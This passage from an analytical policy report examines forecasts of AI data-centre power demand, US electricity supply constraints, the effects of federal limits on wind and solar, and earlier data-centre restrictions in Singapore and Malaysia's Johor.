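In early 2025, RAND extrapolated the growth of chip supply to forecast how much power AI data centres would need worldwide. It expected them to need 10 GW of extra capacity in 2025 alone, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, which is growth of about 70% a year from 2027. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, traces the 70% to an estimate of how fast chip makers could raise their output. That estimate ranged from 30% to 100%.

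So far RAND's forecast looks too low, if anything. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, put total AI capacity for 2025 at about 21 GW, which matches RAND's starting point of 10.7 GW plus the expected 10 GW. Epoch AI later estimated world capacity at about 30 GW by the last quarter of that year. From there, growth of 50% a year would bring capacity to 68 GW at the end of 2027, and growth of 61% a year would bring it to 327 GW at the end of 2030.

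EPRI and Epoch tried several methods side by side, all starting from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and all giving the United States half of the total:

| Method | Annual growth | World in 2030 | United States in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in installed Nvidia chips | 64% in power | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Extend chip production, as RAND did | 70% in power | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Extend the 2025 rise in cloud companies' investment | 40% in spending | 100 GW | 50 GW |
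| Use Bloomberg Intelligence's investment forecast | 5% in spending | 60 GW | 30 GW |

The first method starts from the processing capacity of installed Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. As new generations of chips arrive, the work they do per watt rises about 1.4-fold a year, so the power they need grows only about 1.64-fold a year (2.3 ÷ 1.4). EPRI concluded from these methods that American AI capacity could rise from 5 GW in August 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030.

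The forecasts depend more on their starting points than on their methods. EPRI and RAND used almost the same growth rate to reach 140 GW and 327 GW, but RAND applied it to a base about twice as large. Epoch's later figure of 30 GW makes EPRI's base look much too small. Growth of 64% a year from 30 GW would give about 356 GW worldwide in 2030, slightly more than RAND forecast. Taking half of the 30 GW as the American share gives 15 GW, three times EPRI's figure from a few months earlier. Reaching 50 GW from 15 GW would require growth of only 27% a year.

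The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to grow more slowly. It calculated that they used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but it projects that their use will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the capacity of all data centres worldwide at 120 GW and projects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports. Adding those 90 GW to Epoch's 30 GW gives roughly 120 GW of AI capacity, little more than a third of RAND's figure.

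A count of actual projects gives a mid-range forecast for the United States. *The AI Boom Is Running Into a Wall*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, cites Epoch data that put large American AI sites at 10.3 GW, rising to about 35 GW by the end of the decade, with most of the increase by 2028. Such counts are probably too low for the later years, because companies have not yet announced everything they will build by 2030.

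The power for a single training run is growing faster than the total. In 2025 the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW. To project this growth, EPRI and Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute, about 4.2-fold a year, by the gains in chip efficiency and by the lengthening of training runs, which spreads the work over more days. By this method, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Both publications state that they do not model whether anyone could supply that much power to one developer. Their forecasts, like RAND's, describe what AI companies would use if electricity were no obstacle.

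### Is power already the limit?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in March 2025 that electricity would limit American AI. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, ahead of chips. It cites waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, and says the big cloud companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned.

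The CSIS argument about supply depends on the difference between nameplate capacity, which is what a power plant can produce under ideal conditions, and effective capacity, which is what grid operators can count on when demand peaks. American nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. But much of the new capacity was wind and solar, and much of what closed was coal. PJM, the largest American grid operator, credits a coal plant with 84% of its nameplate capacity, a gas plant with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. CSIS applied these factors to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stagnated and may have declined, which few people noticed because demand was flat for most of that period.

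OpenAI helped to pay for the CSIS paper and would gain from most of its recommendations, including faster permits and federal loan guarantees. Authors without that connection have since reached similar conclusions. *Powering AI*, a brief Webster and Willey (2026) wrote for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, says that electricity "is already a bottleneck for US data centers". *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), reports that nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and attributes this to a shortage of power equipment.

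In a December 2025 newsletter, Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI took the opposite view, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Several facts support them.

Large sites have kept getting power. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites around the world by satellite, and their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to Tom's Hardware. In the United States, construction spending on data centres in early 2026 was nearly four times as high as a year earlier, according to NYU DRI. Builders who spend that much probably expect to get electricity for their sites, although some of them may be wrong.

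If electricity were much scarcer than chips, there should also be large stocks of chips waiting for power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about a fifth of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. With the stock tripling in a year, a normal lag of two and a half months between sale and first use would account for all of that unused capacity. The estimates are consistent with some idle chips in Virginia, but not with a worldwide glut.

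Developers can also pay far more for electricity than other customers, because electricity is a small part of their costs. The United States has expanded its power supply quickly before. CSIS itself notes that companies added over 220 GW of gas plants from 2001 to 2005.

TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* exaggerates the shortage. It cites a report by the insurance broker Howden, which found that data centres' power demand had grown by 19% a year since 2000 and the grid by 2%. The "10x" is the ratio of those growth rates. Data centres accounted for about 5% of the grid in 2025, so 19% growth in their demand equals just under 1% of the grid. By these figures, their yearly growth took up about half of what the grid added. That share will rise as data centres grow.

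Much of the disagreement is about location. A seven-year wait in Northern Virginia limits companies that have to build there, but companies that mainly train models can go elsewhere, and CSIS describes them doing so. It reports that 29 states expected their data-centre capacity to more than double, and that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had hosted none, attracted projects of several gigawatts. In the leakage formula, this is absorption. So far, scarce power has affected where and when companies build in the United States more than it has limited how much they build.

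### How much power there will be by 2030

RAND has since published a series of studies of electricity supply. By its count, companies plan to bring 151 GW of new grid-connected capacity and 149 GW of on-site capacity into operation by 2030. TechRepublic reports that the total falls to 82 GW, with 33 GW on the grid and 49 GW on site, after RAND allows for projects that fail, old plants that close and sources that may not be available at peak demand. Most of the planned grid capacity is in Texas, and some other regions could end the decade with less available power than they have now.

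Whether 82 GW is enough depends on which demand forecast is right. If American AI grows from 15 GW to 50 GW, it will need another 35 GW, leaving 47 GW for factories, electric cars and everyone else. If it grows by 64% a year, it will need more than 160 GW of extra power by 2030, and the 82 GW would cover only about half of that. Under the lower forecast, a restriction would substantially reduce the country's compute only if it were severe or aimed at the regions where power is scarcest. Under the higher forecast, electricity would limit AI even without a restriction, and any new rule would add to the shortage.

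The 82 GW figure is uncertain because it depends on how many planned power plants get built. RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025) calculated that each percentage point increase in the completion rate would add about 5 GW. A five-point increase would add 26 GW and bring the net gain on the grid to about 58 GW. Delaying half of the planned closures of gas and coal plants would add 22 GW. A lower completion rate would similarly reduce supply, so federal limits on wind and solar could remove a good deal of it by causing more projects to fail.

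RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimated what reforms could free by 2030. The researchers began with 66 barriers, kept the 17 that the federal government could help to remove in time, and sorted them into four groups:

| Reform | Extra capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster permits | 16–54 GW |
| Faster and cheaper grid connections | 65–130 GW |
| Better use of existing transmission lines | 0–7 GW |
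| More use of backup and on-site generators | 11–106 GW |
| Total | 92–297 GW |

The total is the sum of the four ranges, so reaching the top of it requires every reform to succeed fully. RAND also writes that the barriers depend on one another, so a power plant with a quick permit still has to wait if the connection queue is full. Some gigawatts may therefore be counted in two rows. Even so, the low end is larger than the 82 GW of net additions in RAND's forecast, which suggests that government procedure holds back about as much power as the industry is on course to deliver. A government that can free 92 GW by speeding up its procedures could presumably withhold a similar amount by slowing them down, without passing any law about data centres.

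### Too few power plants or too few connections

A data centre can be left without power by a shortage of generation or a shortage of connections. In a shortage of generation, the region's power plants cannot meet total demand at the hour of the year when supply is tightest. In a shortage of connections, the electricity is available but cannot reach the data centre, because the grid operator has not finished its connection studies or a line or substation has not been built.

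Works in Progress argues that America's main shortage is of grid connections. Before a grid operator connects a new plant, it simulates the effect on the network at peak demand and works out what upgrades the plant would need. If the developer then withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it. Developers have withdrawn 72% of connection requests made since 2000, so operators often have to repeat studies. For agreements signed in 2023, the median wait from request to agreement was 34 months, not including the time to build the upgrades.

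A blocked queue can also cause a shortage of generation. In 2025, electricity suppliers in PJM's area paid $14.7 billion at auction to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Yet many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting to connect to its grid for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that connecting 30% of them would have cut the cost of the auction by 63%.

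Some regions are short of generation or soon will be. In 2025, PJM failed to buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand, and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. PJM also saw a risk of blackouts by 2027, according to Bousso's February 2026 Reuters column, *US AI boom faces electric shock*. But such forecasts rely on data centres' connection requests, which are a poor guide to future demand. ERCOT had 226 GW of requests from large users in December 2025, more than two and a half times the highest demand it has ever served.

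Equipment is scarce whatever else a region lacks. Buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and data centres, used to wait two to two and a half years and now wait four to five, according to NYU DRI. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) finds weak points in the supply of equipment for on-site and temporary power as well as for the grid. These shortages make sites that already have high-capacity grid connections valuable. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) rated 22 possible locations, including Energy Department land and three retired plants. Most showed only moderate potential, and the researchers considered it essential to reuse existing infrastructure.

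The effect of a restriction depends on whether grid connections or generation is in short supply. If connections are short, a ban on new gas plants might make no difference to data centres for years, because the plants would have been stuck in the queue anyway, while a pause on new connections would hurt them at once. If generation is short, the ban would probably do more harm than the pause, because a new power plant helps every customer, and connecting data centres faster only adds demand that the supply can't meet.

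### Ways round the grid

The best-known case of on-site generation is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. According to Works in Progress, xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting for an upgrade, and planned to keep them as a backup once the grid connection was ready. The site's first 100,000 chips needed about 150 MW. The remaining capacity was presumably partly for the expansion that soon doubled the site and partly for spares, since a data centre without a grid connection has no other source of power when a turbine fails.

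Electricity from small or rented turbines costs far more than from a large power station, but AI companies usually accept this because waiting costs them more. By early 2026 the consultancy Cleanview had found 46 American data centres with plans for their own power plants, mostly gas-fired, Bousso reports. Their combined 56 GW was about 30% of all planned data-centre capacity. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines for on-site power, according to TechRadar.

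Gas turbines are in short supply. CSIS found in early 2025 that the main manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028, so a company that ordered a turbine then was unlikely to have a working plant before 2030. A year later, executives at Siemens Energy and GE Vernova told investors they were sold out for years ahead. Orrerie's *The Power Bill*, a little-known online publication whose figures should be treated with some caution, puts GE Vernova's backlog at about 100 GW, the wait at roughly three years and the price at around $600 per kilowatt. At that price, the turbines for a 1 GW site cost $600 million, compared with some $44 billion for the data centre, so the wait is a much bigger obstacle than the price. Some companies have turned to converted jet engines, but Tom's Hardware reports shortages of those too, especially of turbine blades.

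Another option is fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, so buyers avoid the queue for turbines. Like turbines, they need a gas pipeline and leave the owner exposed to the price of gas, which TechRadar says has jumped because of the conflict in the Middle East. Turbines also cause noise and air pollution, which provoke the kind of local opposition that leads to moratoria. RAND's discount seems to reflect some of these difficulties, since its forecast includes only a third of the 149 GW of planned on-site capacity.

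A data centre can also get power sooner by agreeing to use less of it at certain hours. Grid operators build for the hours of highest demand, so much of the system is idle the rest of the year. On average, the American grid delivers around 40% of what it could, according to a think-tank report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Study Says Grid Can Handle AI Power Surge*. A Duke University study, discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, argues that the existing system could already power a very large increase in data centres.

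A region with 100 GW of dependable supply and a peak demand of 98 GW could not power a new 5 GW data centre at all hours, because peak demand would rise to 103 GW. But if demand from other users exceeds 95 GW for only 50 hours a year, the data centre could switch off during those hours, or run on its own batteries and generators, and the region would need no new power plant. Even if the owner stops all work during those hours, the loss is small. A 1 GW site costs $7.9 billion a year, not counting electricity, so 50 idle hours waste about $45 million, compared with nearly $2 billion for a three-month wait.

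PJM announced plans in January 2026 to require new large users either to bring their own supply or to accept such cuts. The IEA thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 GW of batteries worldwide by 2030. Flexible demand helps with a shortage at the peak, but it cannot replace a missing power line, and a company cannot easily stop serving customers who expect answers on a hot afternoon. RAND's supply forecast assumes that data centres never reduce their demand, so it probably overstates the shortage somewhat.

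A state that pauses grid connections but allows on-site gas power delays only the developers without turbines on order. If it also refuses air permits for the turbines, it effectively stops construction.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Losing compute does not slow AI in equal proportion, because models also improve through better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, the physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, then a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes

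years = log(1,000) ÷ log(*c* × *a*)

Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year and that physical compute grows 3.3-fold a year without a restriction and twofold with one. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 9.9-fold a year without the restriction and sixfold with it, so the thousandfold gain takes 3.9 years instead of 3.0. After three years, the restricted country has 8 times its starting physical compute instead of 36 times, which is less than a quarter of what it would have had, but it reaches the thousandfold gain only about ten months late.

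These rates are illustrative, and the algorithmic one is especially hard to measure. The delay depends heavily on it:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Years with compute growing 3.3-fold | Years with compute growing twofold | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Twofold | 3.7 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Threefold | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Fivefold | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The table treats the two rates as independent, which they probably are not. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments took up roughly a third of AI's power in 2025, about as much as training or inference, according to Epoch AI. If the shortage of compute also slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, the thousandfold gain would take 5.0 years, and the delay would grow from ten months to two years. A laboratory could reduce this effect by giving experiments a larger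 share of its chips, but that would leave fewer to serve customers.

The faster path is also unlikely for the United States, with or without a restriction. If compute grows 3.3-fold each year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient, AI needs 2.4 times as much power each year. Starting from 15 GW at the end of 2025, American AI would need almost 200 GW by the end of 2028, far more than RAND expects the country to add by 2030. If compute doubled every year instead, it would need about 44 GW, which is roughly consistent with the forecasts. Part of the slowdown in the example would therefore happen anyway, and a restriction would cause only the additional slowdown.

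## Estimates of what limits on wind, solar and storage do to data-centre power

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has promoted data centres while making it harder to build wind and solar farms, which make up about two thirds of the generating capacity American developers planned to add in 2026. The limits on wind and solar are a restrictive energy policy, even though their purpose has nothing to do with AI. Unlike a moratorium, they let companies build data centres, but those companies may have less electricity to run them.

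### The measures and the court rulings

In January 2025 President Trump froze federal permits and leases for wind farms by executive order. Seventeen states and Washington, D.C. sued, and on 8 December a federal judge ruled the order unlawful. The Justice Department dropped its appeal in June 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Administration Drops Effort to Halt Wind Energy Projects Across the US*.

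The Interior Department also stopped work on offshore wind farms that already had permits. It halted Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, in August 2025, and a judge let construction resume a month later. On 22 December it halted all five offshore wind farms then under construction, citing a classified report on radar interference (see the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders For Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects*, 2026). By 2 February 2026 judges had granted preliminary injunctions letting construction continue on all five while the lawsuits proceed. Nilsen reports in *Trump's attempts to kill offshore wind aren't working* (2026) that the halt cost the largest project, off Virginia, more than $5 million a day.

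The budget law of 4 July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, is harder to undo, because only Congress can restore the wind and solar tax credits it ended. Developers could previously have claimed these credits until at least 2032. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a brief for the Environmental Defense Fund, reports that the law limits them to projects that begin construction by July 2026 or are running by the end of 2027. Batteries, nuclear plants and geothermal plants kept their credits, with new restrictions. In August 2025 the Treasury made the construction deadline harder to meet by ending a rule that let developers qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost. A judge threw out that change in June 2026, about a month before the deadline.

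Another obstacle was a July 2025 memorandum on federal permits, which required three senior political appointees, including Interior Secretary Burgum, to approve nearly every step for a wind or solar project. On 21 April 2026 Judge Denise Casper blocked this policy and several others, but only for members of the nine groups that had sued (Reuters, in Newsmax, *Judge Blocks WH Actions Impeding Wind, Solar Projects*, 2026). In June the government failed to have the case thrown out (Farah, *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*, 2026).

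In August 2026, a judge in Oregon ordered the Pentagon to complete its stalled reviews of onshore wind projects (Tamborrino 2026, *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*). But four days later, another court allowed the government to reconsider the permits of Atlantic Shores, an offshore project (Zhang 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*).

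In October, Taylor and Reolfi wrote that courts had reversed some of the administration's measures while others remained in effect. Their list includes blocked permits for a Nevada solar farm that would be the country's largest, payments to offshore developers who cancel projects, a ban on imported solar inverters, and tariffs. The tariffs also affect batteries, which the budget law largely spared.

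### How much capacity the models remove

Jenkins, Farbes and Haley (2025), in *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill On The US Energy Transition*, give separate figures for 2030 and 2035. Their model, developed at Princeton University and the firm Evolved Energy Research, simulates investment across the energy system. They compared a future under the budget law with one in which Trump repeals climate regulations but the tax credits survive. The law reduces new capacity as follows:

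| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 29 GW | 140 GW |
| Wind | 43 GW | 160 GW |
| Total | 72 GW | 300 GW |

The comparison measures only the effect of the law, so it leaves out the stop-work orders and permit reviews. It has not been peer-reviewed, and Jenkins advises several clean-energy companies.

Energy Innovation, a San Francisco think tank that supports clean energy, puts the loss at 340 GW of generating capacity by 2035. The consultancy Rhodium Group also modelled the law. A paper from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources says 53 to 59% less new clean capacity would be added between 2025 and 2035, a range that appears to be Rhodium's.

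*Glass Half Full*, a July 2026 commentary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, seems to contradict this by calculating that 74% of new clean capacity survives the change of policy (Bermel, 2026). But Bermel counts from 2021, so her total includes plants that developers finished before Trump took office. For example, if developers built 100 GW before he took office and would then build 300 GW under the old policies or 150 GW under the new ones, later construction would fall by half, yet 250 GW of the 400 GW total, or 63%, would survive. Bermel also used Energy Innovation's model, so her result is not an independent check on that group's estimate.

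In her breakdown by technology, 47% of the new onshore wind expected under the old policies is still built, compared with 80% of large-scale solar and 83% of battery storage. Solar and batteries lag the old path by about two and a half years, and onshore wind by more than eleven.

The consultancy BloombergNEF expected smaller losses of 35% for wind, 5% for solar and 7% for storage, according to Energy Connects' *Trump's Tax Bill Would Dampen, But Not Quash, the Clean Energy Buildout*. BloombergNEF modelled the House version of the bill, which differed from the final law. Wind has the largest losses in all these estimates.

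The permit restrictions may add to the losses. According to PV Tech's *US judge temporarily lifts de facto blockade of solar and wind projects* (2026), an expert report cited in Judge Casper's ruling found that 57.2 GW of wind and solar projects had been cancelled, or were at serious risk of being cancelled or delayed beyond 2029, because of the restrictions. Losing the tax credits would probably have stopped some of these projects anyway, so the 57.2 GW cannot simply be added to the 72 GW.

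### What happens to prices

Energy Innovation (2025) forecasts that the law will raise wholesale electricity prices by 25% by 2030 and 74% by 2035, and consumers' rates by 9 to 18% by 2035. Its estimate is high partly because it assumes that little can replace the missing wind and solar farms, with the supply chain allowing no extra gas plants for five years and only 19 GW of them by 2035.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favours clean energy, found a much smaller effect. Its report *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026) calculates that restoring the tax credits would cut total wholesale electricity costs by 4%. That figure is the change in the cost of the whole system, whereas Energy Innovation's 74% is the change in price in a single year. In many wholesale markets the most expensive plant in use sets the price for everyone, so prices can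 rise much faster than costs.

Estimates for households cover more than electricity. Jenkins and colleagues expect the average household's energy costs to rise by $165 a year in 2030 and $280 in 2035. Scientific American's *Higher Bills, Hotter Planet* reports that Rhodium expects a rise of $78 to $192 in 2035, mainly because fewer people would drive electric cars and more would pay for petrol.

Even the largest price rise in these forecasts would not make AI data centres unprofitable. Electricity is about 7% of a large site's annual cost, according to Epoch AI, so a 74% rise in its price would increase that cost by roughly 5%. A three-month wait for power would cost much more.

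### What developers have built

Developers added 53 GW of capacity to the American grid in 2025, the most since 2002, according to the Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar accounted for 27.2 GW and batteries for 15 GW. Developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026. Climate Solutions News' *Solar and Batteries Dominate the 368 US Power Plants Built This Year* (2026) gives figures for the first half of that year, also based on EIA data.

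| Source | Planned for all of 2026 | Added January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 11.5 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | 8.2 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 5.5 GW (onshore only) |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 2.7 GW |

Developers finish many plants late in the year, but they also miss their targets. EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 developers expected to add 64 GW that year. They built 83% of that. If they built the same share of their 2026 target, they would add about 71 GW, still a record. Two thirds of the onshore wind capacity came from SunZia, a pair of New Mexico wind farms that took about a decade to develop, so that capacity is weak evidence about the market since 2025.

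The pattern was the same in the year to 30 September 2026, when the US added 62.3 GW of renewables and storage, more than 20 times the net increase in fossil and nuclear capacity. These figures come from an analysis of official data by the SUN DAY Campaign, which promotes renewable energy, as reported in UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*.

The models predicted a rush to claim the expiring credits, so record construction is consistent with them. BloombergNEF expected new capacity to fall in 2029. Cancellations are an earlier sign of trouble. Taylor and Reolfi report that in 2025 developers cancelled 13.1 GW of clean projects (4.7% of those planned at the start of the year) and 1.5 GW of fossil projects (2.9%). Developers cancelled roughly 8 GW of clean projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Truthout.

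### From fewer wind and solar farms to fewer running chips

Few data centres depend on a particular wind or solar farm. A technology company usually signs a contract for a farm's output, but its data centres draw electricity from the grid, which is supplied by whichever plants are running. Google signed 170 agreements covering more than 22 GW of clean electricity between 2010 and 2024, according to Clemmer and colleagues. If a developer abandons a farm that Google has a contract with, Google's data centres keep running, but the grid has less power for all its customers.

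The most exposed data centres are those still waiting for grid power in places where most new supply is solar, wind and batteries. Texas had 40% of the solar capacity and 53% of the battery capacity planned for 2026. It has little federal land, so losing tax credits matters more there than the Interior Department's permit reviews. Those reviews matter a great deal in Nevada. The offshore wind farm near Virginia is important because its builder, Dominion Energy, also supplies much of the state's data-centre cluster. Sites with their own gas turbines are largely protected.

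The 72 GW that Jenkins and colleagues remove by 2030 is nameplate capacity. At PJM's rates of 13% for solar and 34% for onshore wind, the loss of effective capacity is much smaller:

29 GW × 0.13 + 43 GW × 0.34 ≈ 18 GW

The same calculation for 2035 gives about 73 GW. These figures are rough because PJM's percentages do not suit every region and solar is worth more with batteries.

RAND forecasts 82 GW of additional power by 2030. Subtracting 18 GW leaves 64 GW, although RAND's allowance for failed projects may already include part of this loss. Under the lower of the two demand forecasts, AI needs another 35 GW, which leaves 29 GW for other users. Under the higher one, AI needs more than 160 GW, and losing 18 GW could reduce new AI capacity by up to 18 GW.

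### How fast other sources can fill the gap

Existing power plants can make up part of a shortfall in wind and solar power almost immediately. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* models what happens if data centres grow faster than expected and use 14% of American electricity in 2030 instead of 10%. Developers cannot build many more plants by then, so existing gas and coal plants run for more hours and meet 55 to 85% of the extra demand. Rhodium did not model limits on clean power, but a grid short of wind and solar would probably respond in much the same way.

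Existing gas and coal plants could run for more hours outside peak times. Gas-fired generation fell by 3.3% in 2025, according to Electrek (2026), and coal-fired generation by 6.7% in the first nine months of 2026. But running plants for more hours does not help on the hottest afternoon of the year, when they are all already in use, unless data centres agree to cut their demand then.

Keeping old coal plants open also helps meet peak demand. In Bermel's model, the country has over 100 GW of coal capacity in 2030 under current policy, compared with roughly 60 GW under the old policies. At PJM's rate of 84%, the 40 GW difference provides about 34 GW at the peak, more than the 18 GW lost from wind and solar. This comparison makes current policy look somewhat better than it is, because it combines two models and because Bermel's model has slightly less gas capacity under current policy. Still,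 the administration's combined policies may not reduce dependable power by 2030. Plant owners are already postponing closures, partly because of federal emergency orders, and in 2025 they retired less than 1 GW of coal capacity, the least since 2009.

This advantage is largely gone by 2035. In the model, about 80 GW of coal remains under current policy and little remains under the old policies. The extra coal provides at most 67 GW at the peak, while the loss from wind and solar is about 73 GW.

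New gas plants have higher costs and longer lead times than renewables, according to S&P Global (2026). Clemmer and colleagues report that the turbine shortage has delayed some gas plants by up to seven years. Federal energy regulators expect fossil and nuclear plants together to add only 11.6 GW of net capacity by August 2029.

Batteries are much quicker to build. EIA (2026) reports that the country had nearly 52 GW of battery storage by mid-2026 and that operators plan another 54 GW over the following two and a half years. Batteries can carry a data centre through an evening peak, but they only store electricity, so with fewer solar farms they have less cheap power to charge from.

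The cancelled and delayed projects in these figures are power plants. None of the figures includes an AI project that a company cancelled or moved abroad because of the federal measures.

### Who pays if AI companies outbid other users

If AI companies buy the power that other customers wanted, those customers bear the burden of the limits. The country loses little or no compute, so foreign sites have little or none to replace.

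In Rhodium's demand study, faster data-centre growth raises the cost of running the electricity system in 2035 by 13 to 15%. Residential rates rise by about 2%, because households share the higher cost without using much more electricity. Commercial rates fall by about 3%, because data centres are commercial customers and their growth spreads that group's costs over far more sales. These changes come from demand alone, and a shortage of wind and solar would add to them.

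Clemmer and colleagues estimate that data centres will account for $886 billion to $978 billion of electricity costs between 2026 and 2050, or 18% of the national wholesale total. Regulators could make data-centre companies pay these costs. Under the administration's voluntary pledge, data-centre developers would pay for new power supply and grid upgrades. Rhodium thinks the pledge could partly protect households, but competition for transformers and power plants would still make every other grid project more expensive.

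### The AI race and the need for power at all hours

Energy Innovation argues that the budget law makes electricity more expensive during "the next five critical years in the global AI race". The Solar Energy Industries Association, whose members lose money from the restrictions, says solar and storage are key to American leadership in AI because they are cheap and quick to build. Anthropic's comparison of Chinese and American power construction supports this concern, although it covers all sources of electricity. The argument that restrictions help rival countries is strongest for the years to 2030, when no new gas plant would be available to replace a blocked solar farm.

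The administration argues the opposite. According to AP's *Federal judge strikes down some Trump administration actions* (2026), Trump says fossil fuels will lower costs, make the power supply more reliable and help the United States keep its lead in AI. Newsmax reports that his directives to the Interior Department, cited in the department's 2025 memorandum, called wind and solar "expensive and unreliable". The argument is that data centres run day and night, so they need gas, coal and nuclear plants that can do the same.

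PJM's percentages partly support this argument. The 43.4 GW of solar planned for 2026 counts as 5.6 GW at the peak, only slightly more than the 4.9 GW from 6.3 GW of new gas plants. But a data centre can run on solar during the day, and on batteries and existing gas plants at night. Developers increasingly build solar and batteries together. According to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026), over 16% of the large-scale solar capacity added by September 2026 shared a site with working batteries, and the share is above 30% in plans for 2027 and 2028.

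The need for reliable power is a reason to keep coal plants open and build gas and nuclear plants, and it could also justify moving subsidies to those sources. It is a much weaker reason to stop work on nearly finished wind farms, because that removes electricity without adding a reliable plant. KIOS's *Offshore wind developer prevails in U.S. court* (2026) reports that Revolution Wind's lawyer told the court the project was nearly 90% complete and weeks from delivering its first power when the December order stopped it.

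## Past restrictions in Singapore, Ireland, the Netherlands and China

Four governments have restricted large computing facilities since 2019, and enough time has passed to see how companies responded. Singapore stopped approving new data centres, Ireland stopped most new grid connections for them, and Dutch authorities paused large sites. China banned Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised computers to earn digital currency.

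None of these governments was trying to slow AI, but the companies they turned away faced much the same choices as an American AI developer would under a moratorium. The results are hard to interpret because demand for computing was growing almost everywhere. When a neighbouring country's computing capacity grows after a ban, part of that growth would have happened anyway, and only the rest counts towards the leakage rate.

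### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It has little land and energy, and data centres use more than 7% of its electricity, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*. In January 2022 the trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, announced that building could resume, but that the government would be "more selective", Data Centre Magazine (2022) reported.

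The government then held a competition, on strict terms, for a small amount of capacity. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026) lists the winners of the 80 MW the government awarded in 2023: Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* describes a limit of 60 MW a year and an efficiency rule that cooling and other overheads could add no more than 30% to the computers' own energy use.

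Capacity in Singapore kept rising during the pause because companies could finish projects the government had already approved. At the end of 2021, the country had about 70 data centres with just over 1 GW of capacity. Google opened its third in August 2022 and Meta planned to open one in 2023, according to the property consultancy JLL. By 2024 the government counted more than 1.4 GW. The shortage appeared first in the market for data-centre space, where less than 2% was vacant in 2022 and prices rose.

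Johor is the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. In May 2023 JLL thought Johor could see 500 to 700 MW of data centre capacity, according to a news release carried by Public (2023). In February 2024 DC Byte (2024), which tracks the industry, counted more than 1,500 MW, most of it added within three years. Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore’s data centre investment prospects dim, says report* says the research firm BMI later put the figure above 1,800 MW, with another 285 MW on the Indonesian island of Batam. Much of this capacity had not been built. DC Byte's total includes early-stage sites, and in August 2026 the rating agency Fitch said much of the capacity announced in the Asia-Pacific region was still in planning, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

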